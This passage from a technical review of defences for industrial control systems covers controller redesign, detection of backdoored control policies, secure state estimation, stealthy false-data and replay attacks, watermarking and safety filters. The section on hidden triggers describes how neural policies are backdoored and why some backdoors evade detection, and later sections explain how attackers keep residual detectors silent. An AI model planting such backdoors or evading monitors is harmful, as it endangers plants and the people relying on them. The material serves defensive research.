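An engineer can also reduce the harm from false data by choosing a different controller that behaves the same under normal conditions. Suppose one reactor controller uses the current reading, while another calculates the current state from the previous reading and command. Without disturbances or false data, both send the same commands, so a test under those conditions would find no difference between them. If every reading is 0.7 too high, the reactor settles at about −0.9 with the first controller, as before, but at −1.08, outside the safe set, with the second.

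Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025), in *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn this observation into a design method. They start from a linear controller with a memory ρ, such as the running sum of past errors in an ordinary industrial controller, and replace that memory with

ρ̄ = ρ + Fy

where y contains the measurements and F is a matrix the designer can choose. They then rewrite the controller's equations so that, without disturbances or attacks, the commands stay the same. The choice of F changes only how noise and false data enter the loop.

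Such a choice exists only if some combination of the measurements changes at a rate that depends only on other measured quantities and the commands. This does not require duplicate sensors, because the physics of the plant can link measurements of different quantities.

To choose F, Huisman and colleagues consider an attacker who falsifies certain sensors but stays within the detector's limits. They compute an ellipsoid that contains every state this attacker could cause, and use a linear matrix inequality to find the F that minimises a measure of the ellipsoid's size. The method assumes that the attacker cannot alter the commands, for example because the controller sits next to the actuator. Any part of the plant that is unstable without control must also be visible through sensors the attacker cannot reach. The small reactor fails this condition if its only sensor is under attack.

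They tested the method on a simulation of four connected water tanks and two pumps. The original controller measured only the two lower tanks, but the method required sensors on all four. The size measure, the sum of the ellipsoid's squared half-axes, fell by 11% for an attack on the first tank's sensor and by 16% for an attack on all four sensors. These reductions are roughly equivalent to shortening every axis by 6% and 8%, respectively. In a simulated attack on the first tank's sensor, the new form reduced the disturbance in two tanks and slightly increased it in the other two.

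The improvement is modest, but the method does not change normal performance. It does not guarantee that the plant stays in a given safe set, a problem Huisman and colleagues leave for future work.

### From a gain matrix to a neural network

Signatures and access limits work equally well for neural networks, because they do not depend on what the file contains. Limiting each number to a set range works for a gain, but not for a network, because nobody can judge its weights one by one. Huisman and colleagues' method covers only linear plants and controllers.

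The acceptance test is the hardest part to replace. A gain matrix applies one rule everywhere, so a short calculation covers every state, but a network can behave well in a million tested states and badly in an untested one. For a small network, the verification program described earlier can replace the test, but it must run again after every update. For a large one, operators can run the new version alongside the old one for a while without sending its commands to the plant. This can reveal a corrupted update that makes the controller generally worse, but not one that an attacker has designed to behave normally during the trial.

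### Policies with a hidden trigger

A *backdoored* policy behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its inputs, and then sends the commands the attacker chose. The trigger can be a single unusual reading or a sequence of ordinary-looking events. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training, but *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) shows that altering the weights of a finished policy also works. The operator must therefore protect the stored policy even if its training was clean.

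Most of the research on infrastructure so far concerns models that inform decisions, not policies that control a plant directly. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) report a successful attack on machine-learning systems that detect and locate faults in electrical networks, with 10% of the training data poisoned. *Mind the Intention* (2026) describes backdoors in the forecasts that operators use to run distribution networks. Most experiments on backdoored control policies still use video games and simulated contests.

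*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of detection. It covers TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020, and describes two main detection methods. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights. It is fast and works best on small networks when a set of reference models is available, but it works much less well on large networks. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that sets off the bad behavior. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions.

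Control policies are small compared with language models, which should make their weights easier to analyse. However, a plant operator is unlikely to have many clean and backdoored policies for the same plant to compare against, and Reese and colleagues found that methods developed for one kind of AI often failed on another. They also found that networks can develop similar weaknesses by accident during training, so detecting a trigger does not prove sabotage. Removing a backdoor without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem, and defenders cannot be sure that a repaired model is clean.

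Other methods monitor the policy while it runs. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) records how a policy behaves in an environment known to be free of triggers, then flags combinations of state and action that do not fit this record, without needing access to the weights. Across seven games, it rated a triggered step as more suspicious than a normal one about 86% of the time. Against one recent attack, it caught 75% to 80% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal ones, which would mean about 360 false alarms an hour for a controller that acts once a second.

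Guo and Huang also tested backdoors in separate code next to the policy. Several older detectors did no better than chance against these, while PolicyGuard worked as well as before. This is a strong reason to sign the whole software package, not just the weights.

In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) correct a backdoored policy's actions. They found that a backdoor slightly changes how often a policy chooses each action, even when no trigger is present. Their program compares the policy's choices with a baseline of clean behavior. After five suspicious steps in a row, it begins replacing about half the actions with typical ones. In the game Breakout, triggers cut the average score from 445 to 33, and the correction raised it to 518.

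The results are impressive for games, but a plant may not tolerate the delay. The reactor, for example, leaves its safe set within two steps if the command is stuck at +1. In the single-policy version, the replacement actions also suit a plant poorly, because the program picks them by time step, not by the current state. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may need recalibrating when conditions change, and they have not tested attackers who design a backdoor to avoid detection. Guo and Huang tested such attackers in two games and found that they could not keep the backdoor effective and hidden while preserving the policy's normal performance.

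*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a method that searches for sequences of events that make a policy perform badly, then steers the policy away from them during use. An operator could run the search before deployment, but finding nothing would not prove that the policy is clean.

Theoretical results limit what any search for backdoors can achieve. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of input-output testing will reveal. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), who recount this result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for some networks, even someone who can read every weight can barely tell a backdoored network from a clean one. Their backdoor lets its creator take any input and find a different one to which the network responds almost identically.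 In a plant, such a backdoor might make dangerous readings look ordinary. However, the proof requires a first layer of fixed random weights, and every layer of a control policy is normally trained.

An operator can keep a trigger from making the plant unsafe without finding the trigger. If a verification program proves that a policy keeps the plant in its safe set for every possible reading, the proof also covers readings that contain a trigger. The policy may still waste energy or wear out equipment when the trigger appears, but it cannot take the plant out of the safe set as long as the model used in the proof is correct.

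## Estimating the true state and detecting false measurements

A false reading can drive a well-designed loop out of its safe set. If the small reactor's thermometer always reads s too high, the controller sends −0.9(x + s), and the reactor follows

x(k+1) = 0.3x(k) − 0.9s + w(k)

Without disturbances, the reactor's true temperature deviation from target settles at −0.9s/0.7, or about −1.29s, where s is the thermometer's bias. A bias of 0.8 takes a reactor that starts on target out of the safe set at the third step. The thermometer then reads about −0.2, so the operator sees a reactor slightly below target when it is actually outside the safe set.

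An operator can combine readings from several sensors so that a false one does no harm, or compare each reading with a prediction and raise an alarm when the two differ. Both defences rely on a model that the attacker has not altered.

### Outvoting false sensors

Suppose the reactor has three thermometers, at most one is false, and the controller uses the median. If the true deviation is 0.2 and the false thermometer reads 5, the median is still 0.2. With only two thermometers, one reading 0.2 and the other 1, nobody could tell which is correct. Outvoting q false sensors takes at least 2q + 1 sensors of the same kind.

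Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended this rule to sensors that measure different things. Their plant is linear, with readings

y(k) = Cx(k) + e(k)

where C describes what each sensor measures, and e is nonzero only for the attacked sensors. The attacker can change those readings by any amount but cannot switch to other sensors while the estimator is collecting data. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic because taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state.

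The state can be recovered from T sets of readings exactly when every nonzero vector d satisfies

|supp(Cd) ∪ supp(CAd) ∪ ... ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹d)| > 2q

Here A is the matrix that moves the state forward one step, the exponent is T − 1, and supp lists the sensors with a nonzero entry. If d is the difference between two possible states, the left side counts the sensors whose readings would differ between them. If there were only 2q such sensors, the same readings could come from one state with half of them falsified or from the other state with the other half falsified. The condition therefore means that the plant must stay observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

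The sensors don't have to be duplicates. Suppose two thermometers measure the reactor and a third measures its cooling jacket. Heat flows both ways, and the jacket's deviation z follows z(k+1) = 0.5z(k) + 0.1x(k). Two jacket readings in a row then reveal the reactor's temperature:

x(k) = 10z(k+1) − 5z(k)

The jacket thermometer can show which of the other two is wrong when their readings differ, but only because the reactor heats the jacket.

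No method can correct false readings from half or more of the sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that in almost all linear plants, false readings can be corrected from any number of sensors below that limit, which means one sensor out of three or four, and two out of five or six. "Almost all" has a technical meaning here, and the exceptions include plants where one part has no effect on another. This is common in practice, so an engineer must check how many sensors can be corrected in the actual plant. Collecting readings for more time steps than the plant has states doesn't raise that number.

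The theorem also treats each sensor as a separate target, but one intruder may compromise all three thermometers if they share a gateway or a default password. Voting also requires the engineer to know how each sensor relates to the state, so it cannot repair poisoned records when that relation is unknown.

Computation is the next obstacle. The obvious way to find out how many false sensors a plant can tolerate is to remove one set of sensors after another and check whether the plant is still observable. With p sensors this can take 2ᵖ checks, about a million for 20 sensors and 10¹⁵ for 50. Identifying the false sensors during operation means finding the smallest set of sensors that, if false, would explain the readings, which is NP-hard in general.

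Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a convex approximation that minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of counting them. For three identical thermometers, using one reading from each, it chooses x to minimise

|y₁ − x| + |y₂ − x| + |y₃ − x|

and the answer is the median. The approximation is fast but tolerates fewer attacks. Suppose the third thermometer is three times as sensitive, so that it should read 3x. If the true deviation is 0 but this thermometer falsely reads 3, the approximation chooses x = 1, where the disagreements add up to 2, over x = 0, where they add up to 3. The exact method chooses 0, because only one sensor has to be false. Rescaling the third reading solves the problem here, but it may not be enough in a larger plant.

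The theory assumes noise-free measurements. With noise, uncompromised sensors no longer agree exactly, so the estimator must allow small differences, which an attacker can exploit, though the damage can still be small. The median lies between the readings of the two uncompromised thermometers, so if each is off by at most 0.05, the median is too. The reactor then stays within 0.21 of its target instead of 0.14. The jacket thermometer is a much weaker check, because errors of 0.01 in its readings can shift the reconstructed temperature by 0.15.

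Fawzi and colleagues also show that a local controller can make remote monitoring more resilient when a supervisory system receives sensor readings over a vulnerable network. The local controller must receive genuine readings through a direct wire. If the plant is controllable, the engineer can design this controller so that the supervisory system tolerates the largest possible number of false sensors, and can still choose almost freely how quickly deviations die out.

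### Residual tests and false alarms

If the attacker controls half or more of the sensors, voting fails, but the operator can still test readings against a model. The standard tool is the Kalman filter. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Segovia-Ferreira, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as part of a widely used controller design. At each step, the filter predicts the next state from the model and the last command. It then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the *residual*, the difference between the reading and its predicted value. A large residual suggests a fault or an attack.

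For the reactor, a simple residual is

r(k+1) = y(k+1) − 1.2y(k) − u(k)

where y is the reading. If the readings are true, r equals the disturbance and never exceeds 0.1. When a bias of 0.8 begins, the residual jumps by 0.8 and raises an alarm. A bias that was there before monitoring began is harder to notice, because a constant bias s shifts the residual by only −0.2s. For a bias of 0.3 the shift is −0.06, which is smaller than the disturbances. It shows up in an average of about 100 residuals, provided that the disturbances are random and average out to zero.

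Real sensor noise rarely has a hard limit, so nearly every useful threshold causes some false alarms. A test run once a second with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% produces about nine false alarms a day. If a real attack happened once a year, operators would see more than 3,000 false alarms for each true one. A hundred sensors tested separately this way would produce almost 900 false alarms a day.

Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms from nine a day to about one every three years, if successive errors were independent. They often are not, because one valve movement can disturb several readings in a row. Waiting for the second alarm also gives an attacker more time.

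### How much damage can stay below the threshold

An attacker who controls every sensor and knows the model can keep the residual small. If every false reading matches the prediction exactly, the residual is zero and the readings show a reactor settling on its target. The control commands then shrink to zero and the real reactor runs uncontrolled, so a steady disturbance of 0.1 again takes it out of the safe set in seven steps. If the false readings differ from the prediction by the full threshold of 0.1, the reactor can leave the safe set in seven steps without any disturbance, or in five if a disturbance pushes it the same way.

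Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, calculate how far the estimate can be from the true state under such an attack. They assume that the attacker can replace every measurement but wants to avoid an alarm. Their bound holds for any strategy the attacker uses because it uses only the plant model, the estimator, the detector's threshold and a limit on the disturbances.

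The estimation error no longer shrinks, because no genuine reading corrects it. It follows the plant's dynamics, driven by disturbances and the hidden false data, so for an unstable plant like the reactor it can grow without limit. Stafström and colleagues recommend stabilising such a plant with a local controller that the attacker cannot reach. If a directly wired controller applied −0.9x to the reactor and a remote system only added adjustments, the remote estimate could be wrong by at most (0.1 + 0.1)/0.7, or about 0.29.

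Their main example is a stable plant with two states, disturbances of up to 0.5 and a Kalman filter. In normal operation, the estimation error stays below 1.22. The lowest threshold that they can guarantee to cause no false alarms is about 1.72, and the bound under attack is then

9.97 × 0.5 + 8.36 × 1.72 ≈ 19.37

The first term comes from the disturbances and the second from the false data. The hidden attack raises the bound about sixteenfold. Under attack, a safety filter designed for an error of 1.22 let the simulated plant leave its safe set, while one designed for 19.37 kept it inside.

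A lower threshold restricts the attacker more. Stafström and colleagues tested 1,000 random plants and found that operators could often lower the threshold by a quarter without many more false alarms. In the main example, this would reduce the bound from 19.37 to about 15.8. Even a threshold of zero would leave it at about 5, four times the normal value, because the estimator would still receive no genuine measurements. Stafström and colleagues also prove that if the threshold rules out all false alarms, their bound under attack can never be lower than their normal bound.

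Another option is an estimator that relies less on its measurements. In tests on 100 random plants, this reduced the error bound under attack but usually increased it in normal operation. The bounds are fairly tight. For 90% of another 1,000 random plants, the calculated bound was at most 7% above the true worst case, and for the rest it was at most 44% above. These tests used small linear plants with accurate models, but real plants have model errors.

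### Attacks that leave the residual normal

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, cite results showing that an attacker who knows the model can evade detectors based on these residuals completely. They name three well-known types of hidden attack: replay, zero-dynamics and covert. Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues describe a way to compare attackers by how well they know the plant, what data they can read and what signals they can change:

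| Attack | What the attacker needs | Why the residual looks normal | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old readings and control of the current ones | The readings come from the real plant in normal operation | A secret signal in the commands |
| Zero-dynamics | An accurate model and control of some commands | The false commands move the state in ways the sensors do not register | A sensor that does register the movement |
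| Covert | An accurate model and control of both commands and readings | The attacker removes the effect of the false commands from the readings | A reading or command record beyond the attacker's reach |

These attacks are perfectly hidden only under ideal conditions. A covert attack leaves a trace if the attacker's model is wrong, and a zero-dynamics attack requires a plant whose state can change without affecting its sensor readings. This cannot happen in the small reactor, because its thermometer measures the entire state.

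Of the attacks that falsify measurements, replay requires the attacker to know the least about the system. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, hid what it was doing by replaying recorded normal readings.

Li and colleagues argue that detectors should also check commands. Their *input residual* compares a command with the one the controller's rule would give. A device beside the reactor could calculate u + 0.9x from the genuine reading, x, and the command that arrives, u. This sum is normally zero, whatever the disturbance. If a network attacker adds a bias of 0.8 to the reading sent to the controller, the sum becomes −0.72. The check can therefore distinguish this attack from ordinary disturbances, which a test on the readings alone cannot do.

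The device must have a genuine reading, but then the operator of such a simple plant could run the controller there too, and false data on the network would no longer affect the basic loop. Li and colleagues' approach is more useful where the main controller needs information from many sites and cannot run next to each one.

### Watermarking

In *watermarking*, the controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. Li and colleagues call this active detection, because the operator disturbs the plant on purpose.

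Suppose the reactor's controller sends u = −0.9y + m, where m is the watermark. With genuine readings, the residual is still w and unrelated to m. If an attacker replays old readings, the residual becomes

r = w′ + m′ − m

where w′ and m′ are the disturbance and watermark from the time of the recording. Without a watermark, only w′ is left, which looks normal. With one, the residual contains −m, so the average product of the residual and the current watermark changes from zero to minus the watermark's variance.

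A larger watermark reveals a replay sooner but disturbs the reactor more. The table assumes that disturbances and watermarks are independent from one step to the next. It shows how many readings it takes for the change to reach four times the normal scatter of the average:

| Watermark size relative to disturbances | Increase in the variance of x | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 16 |
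| 1/2 | 25% | 64 |
| 1/5 | 4% | 400 |
| 1/10 | 1% | 1,600 |

At one reading a second, the last watermark would take about 27 minutes to reveal a replay. That could be fast enough for a large tank, but an uncontrolled reactor can leave its safe set before even the largest watermark in the table reveals the replay. The constant small movements caused by watermarking can also wear out valves.

Watermarking does not detect every hidden attack. A covert attacker removes only the effect of the false commands from the readings, so they still contain the correct response to the watermark. An attacker who can read the current commands can also include that response in false readings. The watermark must therefore stay secret while the plant is running, as well as during design.

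### Learned detectors

A residual test needs a model, and engineers often lack one that covers a whole plant. A learned detector instead uses records of normal operation to predict each reading or to flag combinations of readings that do not fit together. It can detect relations between readings that nobody has written down. However, it can also mistake an unusual but harmless operating condition for an attack, and anyone who alters its training data can change what it classifies as normal.

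*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned model with a physical check. It uses a simulation of SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for security research. The learned model, a neural network with memory, was trained on five days of normal records. It reads the last 50 seconds of data and forecasts the next 10.

The physical check uses conservation of mass. When one tank's inlet valve is open and its pump is running, 2.5 cubic metres of water should flow in and 1.8 should flow out every hour, so the volume should rise by 0.7 cubic metres. The check fails if the reported rise is below 0.35 or above 1.05. If the learned model's output matches the sensor readings but the mass balance fails, the program flags the readings as possibly false and the model's output as possibly distorted by them. If the mass balance holds but the model's output suddenly stops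 matching the readings, the program flags the model as the possible source of the error.

In one test, the attacker altered 10% of the records used to retrain the learned model. Without the defences, the attack led the model to approve an unsafe action in 78.5% of trials. The two cross-checks reduced this to 12.1%. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues say they ran 100 trials, but counting each trial once would give whole percentages, so it is unclear exactly what the figures measure. The size of the drop still supports pairing a learned model with a simple physical law.

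The test does not show which detector works better on its own. The mass balance is easy to understand and needs no training, but it covers only tanks with known flows. It can also miss a false level that drifts from the true one by less than 0.35 cubic metres per hour, and after three hours the error could exceed a cubic metre.

Other evidence favours combining data with physics. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues cite work by Menzel and colleagues at a real energy installation, where comparing network traffic with physical measurements greatly reduced false alarms. They also cite criticism of the SWaT data, which contain recording gaps that can make anomaly detectors look more accurate than they are. High scores on this dataset are therefore weak evidence of performance in a working plant.

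Learned detectors are especially vulnerable to an attacker who knows how they work. For a linear model with a fixed threshold, Stafström and colleagues can calculate the largest error such an attacker can cause. A neural network accepts a much more complicated set of readings, and without verification nobody knows which of them would do the most harm. An attacker with a copy of the network could search for those readings, much as attackers search for readings that mislead a learned controller.

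Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that the physical check does not cover an attacker who knows the mass-balance equation and alters both the readings and the command records to satisfy it. They exclude this attacker because the attack would require access to both the plant's data archive and its control logic. However, the 2026 advisory on US infrastructure describes attackers who both changed control logic and falsified what operators saw.

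### Moving target defence

*Moving target defence* regularly changes part of a system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Some versions change physical properties, such as the impedance of power lines. The methods in two studies from 2026 change only how data travel, one by swapping sensor labels and the other by changing network addresses.

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) protects phasor measurement units, which are grid sensors that take synchronised voltage and current readings many times a second. A device that collects the readings swaps some of the sensor labels before sending the data to the control centre, which restores them by using a shared secret or by matching the readings to predicted values. An attacker who alters the data in transit may therefore change the wrong sensor's reading, where the false value is easier to notice. A reinforcement learning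 policy decides which labels to swap and how to restore them.

Haider and colleagues report that less than 3% of attacks remain "stealthy", a figure they calculate by multiplying the share of false values that reach their intended sensor by the share of altered sensors that the detector misses. In the simulated 118-bus grid, the detector missed 6.6% of altered sensors, but only 25.6% of false values reached their target, so the stealthy share was 1.7%. A false value that lands on the wrong sensor and goes unnoticed doesn't count as stealthy, though it may still corrupt the estimate.

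Haider and colleagues also trained an adaptive attacker that sees the grid's state and part of the defender's latest settings:

| Simulated grid | Stealthy share, prepared attacks | Stealthy share, adaptive attacker | Deviation, prepared attacks | Deviation, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.2% | 2.6% | 14.6% | 38.2% |
| 57 buses | 2.9% | 1.8% | 31.9% | 57.8% |
| 118 buses | 1.7% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 20.6% |

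Deviation is the relative error in the recovered readings at the sensors the attacker targeted. On the two larger grids, the adaptive attacker caused more deviation but had a lower stealthy share, so an operator who watched only the stealthy share would think the defence had improved. Haider and colleagues write that deviation rose by up to 2.6 times, but their results for the 118-bus grid show a rise of about 4.1 times. Some of the rise may come from differences in attack size, and the defender also received extra training before the adaptive test.

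The shared secret is a protected channel, and having it stolen can be worse than having no defence. When the control centre relied on the secret alone and 20% of the sensors were shuffled, 46.2% of attacks on the 14-bus grid were stealthy if the attacker had the secret, compared with 30.6% without shuffling. Matching readings to predictions avoids this weakness but is slower. Shuffling also cannot displace values that an attacker alters on the link into the shuffling device, although Haider and colleagues assume the attacker may reach that link.

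They also tried the defence on a real-time simulator connected to one physical sensor and 18 virtual ones. By the end of the session, the detection rate had reached 83.2%, compared with 93% in simulation. Swapping the labels took about 18 milliseconds on average in a three-second cycle, so speed does not seem to be the main obstacle.

BALLAST, the system by Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues, changes the network addresses of a water plant's controllers. A change made while a valve or pump is switching can delay a command. In their simulation, changing addresses every 60 seconds regardless of what the plant was doing pushed the water's acidity out of range 16 times in 50 half-hour runs. BALLAST uses its learned model to forecast the plant's behavior and postpones changes that could be unsafe. It also keeps the old addresses working briefly so that messages already sent can arrive.

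Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues report that BALLAST reduced successful scanning by 85%, with the share of network probes that reached an active address falling from 99.5% to 14.8%. The 99.5% figure is inflated because, with fixed addresses, the attacker found all seven devices in 12 seconds and then spent almost the entire half hour probing addresses already known to be active. The time to find the devices is more informative. BALLAST increased it from 12 seconds to about five minutes, which would hardly matter to intruders who stay in a network for months.

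Without extra protection, an attacker who learned the pattern of address changes predicted the next address correctly 45.2% of the time. After Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues made the timing and the choice of address less regular, this fell to 8.3%. Chance would give 3.1%, so the changes were still partly predictable.

None of the 50 runs with BALLAST left the safe range, compared with five of 50 for a similar method without the safety check. The difference is encouraging but narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Even with no failures in 50 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8% per half hour, or almost three failures a day. The runs also used an emulated network and a simulated plant. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that some commercial network switches may be too slow for their method of changing addresses.

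Neither study shows that moving target defence can replace checks on readings and commands. BALLAST makes devices harder to find but does not inspect the commands they receive. An attacker who already knows a controller's real address, for example from an engineer's compromised workstation, can open a valve as easily as on a network with fixed addresses.

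## Safety filters and fallback controllers

A check between the controller and the valve can stop a dangerous command whether it comes from a poisoned policy, a hidden trigger, an altered gain or an intruder on the network. If the check is small enough to verify, the learned controller can be arbitrarily complex, because the safety proof covers only the check and the plant.

The simplest check is a fixed limit. Suppose a directly wired controller applies −0.9x to the reactor, and a learned controller can only add an adjustment v. The next state is 0.3x + v + w. If a limiter keeps v between −0.6 and 0.6, the reactor cannot leave its safe set, because the terms add up to at most 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1. The rule-based limits at ENEOS confine that plant's policy in a similar way. But a fixed limit must be tight enough for the worst state, even when the reactor is in a safer one. When the reactor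 is exactly on target, an adjustment of 0.9 would be safe, but the limiter allows only 0.6.

### The smallest safe correction

A *safety filter* recalculates the limit at every step. It relies on a *control barrier function* h, which is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. For the reactor's upper limit, h(x) = 1 − x, and for its lower limit, h(x) = 1 + x. A command passes if, for every possible disturbance,

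h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x(k))

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If h is not negative now, this condition keeps it from becoming negative at the next step, and so on indefinitely. The choice of γ determines how fast the plant may approach the edge. At x = 0.5, the reactor's filter accepts commands of up to 0.3 if γ is 1, but only up to 0.05 if γ is 0.5. Unlike a Lyapunov function, which must fall towards the target, a barrier function leaves the controller free to move the plant around inside the safe set.

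When the learned controller proposes a command u_p, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise (u − u_p)², subject to the barrier condition and the actuator's limits

The filter passes a safe proposal unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe command. For a linear plant whose safe set has flat sides, finding that command is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

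The filter rarely has the exact value of the state. Suppose its estimate x̂ can be wrong by at most 0.25, a bound that would come from analyzing the estimator. The plant multiplies this error by 1.2, giving 0.3, and the disturbance can add 0.1. With γ = 1, the filter must therefore keep |1.2x̂ + u| at or below 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. At x̂ = 0.8, a proposed command of 0 would give 0.96, so the filter changes the command to −0.36. Even if the true state is 1, the next state is then at most 0.94.

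A larger error bound makes the filter more conservative:

| Largest error in the estimate | Largest allowed size of 1.2x̂ + u | Largest estimate at which u = 0 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the filter almost completely determines the command, whatever the learned controller proposes. For errors above about 0.29, this simple filter can call for more than the actuator can deliver when the estimate lies outside the safe set. A better filter would rule out states it has already prevented, but for errors above 0.75 no single command is safe for every state within the error range.

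The filter limits the harm a bad controller can do, but it does not improve the controller's decisions. If a corrupted policy always proposes +1, a filter with exact readings will hold the reactor between 0.8 and 1, which is inside its safe set but constantly hot.

### Planning several steps ahead

A filter that checks only the next state can miss a later violation. Suppose the actuator can deliver only 0.25 instead of 1. At x = 0.7, a command of 0 passes a one-step check because the next state is at most 0.94. From 0.94, even full cooling cannot keep the reactor within its safe limit under a steady disturbance of 0.1, and the state rises to 0.98 and then to 1.02.

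This weaker actuator can hold the reactor indefinitely only while the deviation is at most 0.75, since 1.2 × 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.75. A designer can therefore use 0.75 − x as the barrier function. The filter then requires a command of −0.19 or below at x = 0.7.

Finding such a region is hard for a large plant. A *predictive safety filter*, which Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed for learned controllers in 2021, plans ahead instead. Before accepting a command, it searches for a plan, a series of further commands that would bring the plant into a small region already known to be safe without leaving the safe set. If no such plan exists, it substitutes the closest command that has one. If it cannot find a new plan at the next step, it carries out the rest of the old one.

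The longer plan takes more computing time and depends more on the model. Without feedback, an initial error of 0.25 in the reactor's state, combined with disturbances, grows to about 0.8 in three steps. A robust predictive filter therefore plans both which commands to send and how to respond to later readings, so the uncertainty grows more slowly.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The *Simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces an unverified learned controller with a verified fallback controller when the learned one becomes dangerous. A verified decision module makes the switch, and it must do so while the fallback can still recover the plant.

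For the reactor, the fallback could be u = −0.9x. If the learned controller can send commands no larger than 0.3, the decision module has to switch to the fallback once the deviation exceeds 0.5, because one more bad command and a disturbance could take the deviation from 0.5 to 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.

If the switch to the fallback controller takes effect one step late, the learned controller can send two bad commands in a row, and the safe threshold drops from 0.5 to about 0.08. With a delay of two steps, no threshold is safe. To keep the learned controller running for longer, an engineer has to make the switch faster or limit the commands more strictly.

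A module that switches when a detector raises an alarm also needs a way to handle attacks that trigger no alarm. Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2023) propose a monitor that checks during operation whether hidden false data could make a linear plant unsafe, in *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks*. They argue that safety assessments made in advance may miss attacks during long transitions between operating conditions. A Simplex module could use such a monitor to switch to its fallback controller before any alarm.

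### Commands that are safe for every plausible state

The filter's guarantee fails if the estimate is wrong by more than the stated bound. Suppose the reactor's true state is 0.9 but the reported one is 0.2. The filter calculates 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, which is below 0.6, and lets u = 0 pass. The next state is 1.08, outside the safe set even without a disturbance. With the correct reading, the filter would have changed the command to −0.48. In general, an attacker who can feed a safety filter false measurements can make it ineffective.

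Designing for an error of 0.7 would prevent this failure, because the filter would send −0.18 and keep the next state at or below 1. However, it would also cause the loss of freedom shown in the last row of the table. Stafström and colleagues warn that wider margins can harm control performance when the error bound under attack is much larger than the normal one. If the detector's threshold rules out all false alarms, they can guarantee that the normal margin is already enough only for plants where the disturbance that causes the largest estimation error also causes the largest residual, a condition they consider unnatural.

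Spare sensors allow a solution with fewer drawbacks. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that looks for a command that is safe for every state consistent with the sensor readings. Suppose the reactor has two exact thermometers, at most one of which is false, and they read 0.9 and 0.2. Nobody can tell which is right, but the filter can still find a safe command. If the state is 0.9, the command must be −0.18 or lower, and if it is 0.2, any command from −1 to 0.66 is safe. The filter therefore changes a proposed command of 0 to −0.18, which is safe in both cases.

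The secure filter needs fewer sensors than voting. If up to q sensors may give false readings, the filter requires the plant to stay observable after any q sensors are removed, while voting requires this for any 2q. Without noise, the filter's condition leaves a finite number of plausible states.

In a larger plant, the filter checks every group of sensors that could be the genuine ones. For each group, it calculates the past state that best fits the recent readings and discards the group if the fit would require more noise than the sensors can have. It then uses the model to calculate the present state from each remaining past state and adds a safety condition for each. Noise turns every plausible state into a small region, so the conditions become stricter. If both thermometers could be off by 0.05, the filter would send −0.24 instead of −0.18.

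The guarantee holds only while a safe command exists. If the thermometers read 0.9 and −0.9, the first reading requires a command of at most −0.18 and the second requires one of at least 0.18, so no command satisfies both. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that under some attacks every possible controller risks being unsafe. Their proof also assumes that the plant follows its model exactly, with noise only in the measurements. A real plant has disturbances, and a false reading that drifts slowly can be mistaken for a disturbance.

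Tan and colleagues tested the secure filter on a quadrotor drone that had to stay inside a square area while flying a repeated path near its edges. The filter received eight position and velocity signals, in two sets. The attacker altered one position signal by fixing it at a constant value, adding random noise, shrinking it to a quarter of its value, or shifting it by half the distance from the centre of the area to its edge. The drone left the area under every attack except the noise when it used an ordinary safety filter, but with the secure filter it returned to the area and stayed inside, although it kept further from one side under the shifted signal.

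The drone experiment shows that the calculations can run on a drone in flight and that the simplified linear model was good enough for the task. It is weaker evidence about sensor attacks, because the second set of signals was copied from the first in software rather than measured by separate sensors. The theory also covers only one false signal out of eight, but an intruder on the link carrying the second set could alter four. When no safe command existed, the drone hovered at zero velocity. That fallback suits a drone, but the equivalent for the reactor, a command of 0, lets deviations grow.

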